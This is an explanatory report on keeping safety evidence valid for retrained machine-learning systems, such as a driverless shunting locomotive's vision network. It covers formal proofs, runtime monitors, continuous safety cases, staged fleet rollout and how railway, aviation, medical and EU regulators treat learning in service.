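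For these reasons, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that existing work does not deliver provable guarantees for these systems. It puts the limit for one family of methods at about 10,000 neurons. Tools have improved since then, and Zheng and colleagues list proofs about networks that label the parts of an image and about a learned emergency brake combined with a model of the car. But in October 2026 they still see severe difficulties with large models, both in scaling the proofs and in stating what to prove.

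Even a complete proof applies only to a model of the world. A proof that assumes a train decelerates at 0.5 m/s² does not apply when wet rails keep it from braking that hard. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system whose description of the scene omits a pedestrian. All the later reasoning can be formally correct, and the car can still hit the pedestrian.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a weaker, statistical guarantee. A monitor would group past inputs that the network represents in similar ways, then accept a new input only if it fell into a group where the network had been right. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 would again take about 30,000 representative examples per group, all without an error. The researchers have not yet worked out how to combine the guarantees for each group into one for the whole system.

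### Proving only what is needed now

A system visits only a tiny part of its possible states, so checking all of them in advance wastes effort. Henzinger and colleagues propose a monitor that runs while the satellite flies. Every tenth of a second, it calculates where the satellite could be within a set time and checks the barrier function only there. This took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even for the network on which the full check had failed.

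The monitor relies only on the controller's thrust limits, not on how the controller works. It could therefore stay in place when developers retrain the controller, which makes it more useful for a changing system than a proof about one version.

Choosing how far ahead the monitor looks means trading unnecessary warnings against late ones. With the largest network, looking 4 seconds ahead produced a warning in 5 of 323 runs, and looking 20 seconds ahead produced a warning in 181 of the 323. A warning means only that the barrier function is wrong somewhere the satellite could go, so many of these runs might have ended safely. But if the monitor doesn't look far enough ahead, the backup may not be able to act before the satellite leaves the safe region.

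### Keeping part of a guarantee after a change

A proof normally stops applying when the system changes, as does a record of failure-free hours. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) show how to keep part of a proof if the change affects only a known area. In their example, a robot moves through a warehouse with slippery floors, and a certificate guarantees a probability of at least 88 per cent that it will get from one room to the next without hitting a wall.

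The certificate is a function that assigns a number to every position. The number is at most 1 where the robot starts, and it falls on average with each step until the robot reaches its goal or a position whose number is as high as those of the dangerous positions. The chance that the number ever reaches K is therefore at most 1/K, just as a gambler who starts a losing game with one euro has at most a 1 in K chance of ever holding K euros. Every dangerous position has a number of at least 8.3, so the chance of reaching one is at most 12 per cent.

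Now somebody spills water in another room, and nobody knows how the robot will behave there. Lutz and colleagues assume the worst and treat the whole room as dangerous. If m is the lowest number in that room, the guarantee becomes

ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

where ρ is the old guarantee. In the example, ρ′ is 70 per cent, which corresponds to an m of 3.3. If m is below 1, no guarantee remains.

This calculation takes about a thousandth as long as computing a new certificate, which took 15 minutes on average. For a route through several of the nine rooms, the method retained an average guarantee of 38 per cent. Starting from scratch gave 20 per cent, while reworking the old certificates gave 42 per cent but took much longer.

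These guarantees are far too weak for a railway, and the robot's position is just two numbers. The formula requires m to be at least a million to keep the probability of danger below one in a million, so the old proof must already have shown that the system hardly ever enters the changed area. The method covers changed surroundings but not a retrained controller. Retraining can change a network's behaviour everywhere, including at the starting position, which would leave no guarantee at all.

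### Proofs written by AI

Formal proof has also required a lot of human labour. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system. Its roughly 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. AI could greatly reduce this labour. Zheng and colleagues propose that a model write the program, specification or proof, and that a small, independent checker accept or reject it. If the checker finds a mistake, the model tries again. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects wrong proofs.

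This is certified control applied to engineering documents, and it suits a safety layer well. A railway could have an AI model write a new proof whenever the braking program changes. However, checking the proof does not show whether the proved statement is the one that matters, because a specification can be consistent and still omit a hazard such as a person standing between the rails.

Zheng and colleagues also expect contracts between components to make updates easier, because engineers would need to recheck only the part that changed. A braking program's contract can state a distance and a speed, but a vision network's contract would have to state that the network recognises every person within 62 metres, and nobody yet knows how to write that in a form a checker can test against pixels.

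## How can evidence be kept valid in service, and what do regulators accept?

No safety layer or proof yet removes the need for evidence about the vision network, so a railway that keeps retraining the network has to keep checking whether the safety case still holds. A safety case that engineers write once for approval is little help, because after a year of updates nobody may know which of its claims rest on tests of the software now in the locomotives.

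The owner of a continuous safety case keeps it up to date for as long as the system runs. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. Each claim is labelled with its evidence, the assumptions behind it, the monitor that checks those assumptions and the effort needed to renew the evidence. If a monitor finds that an assumption no longer holds, the claim is reopened. After a change to the system, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and plan new evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones.

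For the shunting locomotive, part of such a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption to monitor | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The locomotive can stop within 62 metres from 25 km/h | Brake trials | The brakes achieve 0.5 m/s² | Limit the speed to 19 km/h |
| The cameras can see 62 metres ahead | Trials in the yard | They detect masts at known positions from that distance | Lower the speed further or stop |
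| The network recognises the people who work here | Tests on recorded images | Clothing, weather and light resemble those in the images | Put a driver back on board |
| The new version misses no more people than the old one | Both versions' results on the same cases | Onboard and trackside cameras disagree no more often than before | Restore the old version |

At 19 km/h, the speed in the first row, the locomotive can stop within 62 metres on wet rails, where the brakes decelerate it at only 0.3 m/s².

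Some assumptions fail even when the software is unchanged. EPSF's *Conditions for authorising the use of systems incorporating machine learning algorithms* (2023), a note from the French railway safety authority, gives examples: a sensor ages, a replacement sensor has a different sensitivity, the windscreen in front of a camera changes colour, or the railway introduces a new type of signal gantry.

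Monitors that count accidents or missed people react slowly. Suppose each of the fleet's 500 locomotives meets a person on the track once per 100 hours of running, or about 68 times a day across the fleet. If an update raises the miss rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the next miss will come after about two weeks on average. Safety engineers call such counts lagging indicators.

Leading indicators give an earlier warning. If each locomotive passes 20 masts an hour, the fleet makes about 137,000 mast checks a day. A rise in missed masts from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent would add 137 misses to the usual 1,370, which is too many to be chance, so the railway would notice within a day. But a network can get worse at recognising people while still recognising masts, so somebody has to show that performance on the two is related, which is much harder than counting masts.

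The railway should decide on its responses before the monitors raise an alarm, because afterwards it will be tempting to explain the alarm away. It needs rules for three actions:

- **Stop learning** when nobody has checked the labels on new data, results on old test cases get worse, or a monitor is out of order.
- **Restore an earlier version** when the new one misses a person whom the old one would have detected.
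- **Narrow the permitted use** when the surroundings no longer match the evidence, for example by lowering the speed or excluding fog.

### One retraining, step by step

Suppose the railway replaces its orange work jackets with dark blue ones that have reflective strips. Its procedure for the vision network might run as follows:

1. The onboard and trackside cameras begin to disagree more often. Staff review the recordings and find that the onboard network recognises people in the new jackets too late.
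2. The claim that the network recognises the people who work in the yard is open again. The railway puts drivers back on board.
3. Engineers collect images of the new jackets and have people label them, so that the network's own mistakes do not enter the data. They train a new version on these images and the whole archive, then freeze it and store it with its data and settings.
4. They sort the claims. Those about the brakes and the radio link remain valid. Every claim about recognition becomes uncertain, even for people in orange, because training has changed parameters that all these tasks share.
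5. They test the new version on the computer that the locomotive uses. It must detect every person in the old test cases whom the previous version detected, whatever it gains elsewhere. It must also pass new cases that nobody used in training.
6. The new version runs in shadow mode while a driver, or the old version under a driver's supervision, controls the locomotive. Staff examine every disagreement between the versions.
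7. The railway installs the new version on a few locomotives and keeps the old one ready on board.

Step 5 has to distinguish between harmless and dangerous errors. In an example from EPSF, a network classifies what is ahead of a train as no obstacle, person, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes for a person, animal, tree or rock, but accelerates to the highest permitted speed for smoke, to avoid stopping beside a fire. If retraining makes the network mistake more people for trees, the train still brakes, but if it mistakes even a few people for smoke, the train speeds up towards them, even if overall accuracy has improved.

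Going back to the old version undoes a bad update, but it does not restore the old level of safety when the surroundings have changed. In this case, the old version is the one that has trouble with blue jackets, so the railway would also have to return to the restrictions of step 2.

If the network kept learning in service, nobody could repeat these steps after every parameter change. The railway could instead let a copy of the network learn without controlling anything, and from time to time test a snapshot of that copy and then install it. The locomotive would run a frozen model between updates, so this amounts to periodic retraining.

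To find out why a locomotive failed to brake, investigators must be able to run the same software version on the same input. EPSF therefore wants a robust "black box" to record the input data, but leaves open whether it should store raw sensor data or images that the software has already processed. If each locomotive's network changed every night, the railway would also have to keep each night's parameters for every locomotive.

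### How fast may a fleet grow?

Step 7 leaves open how many locomotives should receive the new version and for how long. Developers commonly start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such an expansion can be. They ask how likely the system is to get through the next stage without a mishap, rather than whether λ is below a limit. In their definition, mishaps include failures that could have caused an accident but did not.

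Let P be the assessor's confidence, before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. Suppose it has run for T hours without a mishap. The confidence that it will run for another kT hours without one is at least the lowest value of

[P + (1 − P) x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P) x]

for any x between 0 and 1. Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T hours. A very bad system would probably have failed by now, and a nearly perfect one will probably survive the next stage too, so the worst case lies in between. For P = 0.9 and k = 5 it is at x ≈ 0.7, which gives a confidence of 94 per cent.

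The table shows the prior confidence P that an assessor needs for different lengths of the next stage.

| Next stage compared with all past running | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Past operation supplies much of the confidence needed for a short stage, but if the stage is 100 times as long as the past record, the assessor has to be almost as confident before seeing that record as after.

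"Length" here means the total running time of all vehicles, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In Bishop and colleagues' main example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With P at 92 per cent, this supports 95 per cent confidence in the next 600 vehicle-months. A fleet that stayed at five would take ten years to reach that total. If ten new vehicles entered service every month, the fleet would reach it in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the period at 15 months or more.

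The same rule would let a railway start with three locomotives and run 15 in the second year, 90 in the third and all 500 in the fourth. The assessor would have 95 per cent confidence in each new stage. The fleet would have run for only 540,000 hours before the final stage, instead of the three million that the SIL 2 limit requires.

The 95 per cent looks too good because it comes mostly from P, the initial belief that the system has no dangerous design fault. Locomotives exactly at the SIL 2 limit would have only an 8 per cent chance of getting through that fourth year without a dangerous failure. Bishop and colleagues think such a belief could be plausible for a simple, thoroughly checked safety monitor in a controlled place such as a factory or a mine, but not for self-driving cars on public roads. It is hardly plausible for a vision network either.

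For cars they suggest a more modest use. Suppose the assessor is 80 per cent sure that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 per cent confidence in each stage. The next stage can then be three times as long as all past running. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After these 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars can continue for another 39 vehicle-months, which takes a little over four months. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, this rule is a good approximation for about the first 100 vehicle-months. After that, the small accident rate starts to matter, and the developer needs further evidence that the rate is even lower.

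The method also requires that neither the system nor its use changes. After retraining, T returns to zero unless the assessor can argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. With T at zero and P at 92 per cent, the railway could run the new version on 25 locomotives in the first week, 125 in the second and all 500 from the third. If it retrained every month, the next version would arrive about two weeks after full deployment, and the assessor would again need to be 92 per cent sure that it had no dangerous fault.

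A single mishap ends all confidence that the system is free of faults, because it proves that the system has one. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong warning. But in a large fleet, even an acceptable system will eventually have a mishap, and their method does not yet cover how to continue after that.

### Who carries the early risk?

Staged deployment justifies each stage as a multiple of past operating hours, so it cannot justify the first stage, when there are none. The case for the first hours depends entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor was 92 per cent confident that the system had no dangerous fault, there may be an 8 per cent chance that it has one, and the people near the first locomotives bear that risk.

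In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that relying on mishap-free testing exposes road users to undue risk, and that starting from a belief that the system is "probably perfect" does not solve this problem. He sees the same problem in phased releases of updates. He proposes building confidence from the safety case instead of from vehicle tests.

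Koopman is right about the first stage. Starting small reduces the number of people exposed to a bad system, but each person working beside one of the first locomotives runs the same risk as if the railway had converted the whole fleet. A driver in the cab or a closed track can reduce that risk. The calculation should not be used as a reason to begin, but it is still useful in the later stages, where it can show that a company is expanding faster than its record justifies.

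### What has recent work tested?

Much of the continuous safety case remains a proposal. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe three phases, covering design, operation and later changes, but built only the first. Their software automatically rewrites part of the safety argument when the system's calculated risks change, but they had to link the results of their other verification tool by hand. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a second. They designed but did not build the monitors that would reopen claims during a patrol and the procedure for renewing evidence after an update.

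They also cite a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with many errors. Existing methods also tend to overestimate what a change affects. For a retrained network, though, it is hard to see how engineers could safely rule out an effect on any claim about recognition.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, went further and updated a claim during simulated driving. Their network detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use it had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With r successes and s failures, they divide confidence in a claim into

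belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

which gives 0.956, 0.043 and 0.001 here. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may not be good enough.

During the drive, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the network misses in each image. If the share exceeds a threshold, the image counts as a violation. The method updates the claim using the results from a series of images. A series without violations gradually raises belief, while violations immediately shift belief to disbelief. Herd and colleagues deliberately make this penalty heavier than ordinary Bayesian updating would, so the result is better suited to triggering an alarm than to estimating the probability that the system is safe.

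The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, so the monitor could always identify what the network had missed. A locomotive in a yard has only substitutes for those true positions, such as masts at known locations or disagreements between cameras. *CUBICS* (2026) combines the same kind of updating with separate performance estimates for different situations. That would suit a network that does well in sunshine and badly in snow, but it still requires a way to find out when the network was wrong.

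### Standards that were written for fixed software

The current edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, dates from 2010. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the standard's position as not recommending AI above SIL 1, but the entry in the standard's table of software techniques covers only AI that corrects faults. The table gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a running system rearranges its software to work around a fault. Developers may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they justify it and get the assessor's agreement.

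Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition will contain little about AI itself and mostly refers to other documents. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment under the same title divides AI into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can handle with existing safety standards, and the draft applies to it directly. Class II needs additional methods, so the draft applies only in combination with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. BSI's draft of the software part leaves it unclear how that part applies to Classes II and III. According to IEC's summary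 of the software part, the new edition adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change.

Much therefore depends on TS 22440, which was still unfinished in spring. Comments on the draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which collects examples, closed on 11 April 2026. An earlier international report, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warns that continuously improving a model undermines its verification, because its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. It adds that a model that keeps learning from common cases may neglect rare but critical ones. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) concludes that developers will need other kinds of safety argument, because AI methods differ so much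 from those the standards recommend.

Railways have their own standards, which build on IEC 61508, so the new edition will affect the locomotive only indirectly. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is closer to a continuous safety case because developers are expected to update the safety case with feedback from operation.

### Approving one version or a plan for changes

The French railway authority, EPSF, gives the clearest answer about learning in service. It writes that, at this stage, developers must freeze learning when the model enters service, because investigators could not otherwise reproduce an incident. It also requires monitoring to ensure that accuracy does not decline. But it lists as open questions whether freezing is both necessary and sufficient, and whether the certification needs periodic review.

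This approach still allows retraining, but the railway would have to show that the new version does not lower the overall level of safety, as French and European rules require for any modification. Approval covers the whole vehicle, not just the network. An internal working group wrote the note to start a discussion, and it is not law. EPSF says in the note that it has no expertise in machine learning.

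In aviation, EASA has taken a similar line. Its 2024 concept paper covers only frozen models and offers no route for learning in service. In November 2025 the agency began turning its guidance into rules with a first proposal, NPA 2025-07. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. Until such rules are final, developers have no basis for assuming EASA will accept an aircraft system that learns in flight.

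The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows more for medical devices, because a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's guidance covers both updates that people release and updates that the software makes automatically, and the updates may differ from one hospital to another. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

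A railway version of such a plan might allow monthly retraining on images of new clothing if the new version passes all the old cases with people in them. Adding a new type of camera would need a separate approval. The plan suits the procedure for the blue jackets well, since the regulator would approve the tests and the rollback rules before anyone knew the results. But the regulator would have to judge a procedure instead of a finished version, and a weak test in the plan would let through every bad update that can pass it.

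The European Union's AI Act similarly allows some changes without a new assessment. If a high-risk system continues to learn after approval, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. The Act also requires developers of such systems to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

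Trains belong to a group of products that are exempt from most of the Act's provisions. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future railway rules. A railway therefore cannot rely on the provision about changes fixed in advance, but the operator of a learning controller in a power grid may be able to.

The question is still open in Britain. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, promised to clarify the safety risks and its expectations by the end of September, in a digital safety strategy and a chapter on the risks of digital systems. The announcement sets no conditions for retraining or learning in service. The regulator also said it would explore how to use AI in its own checks on whether trains and infrastructure can safely work together.
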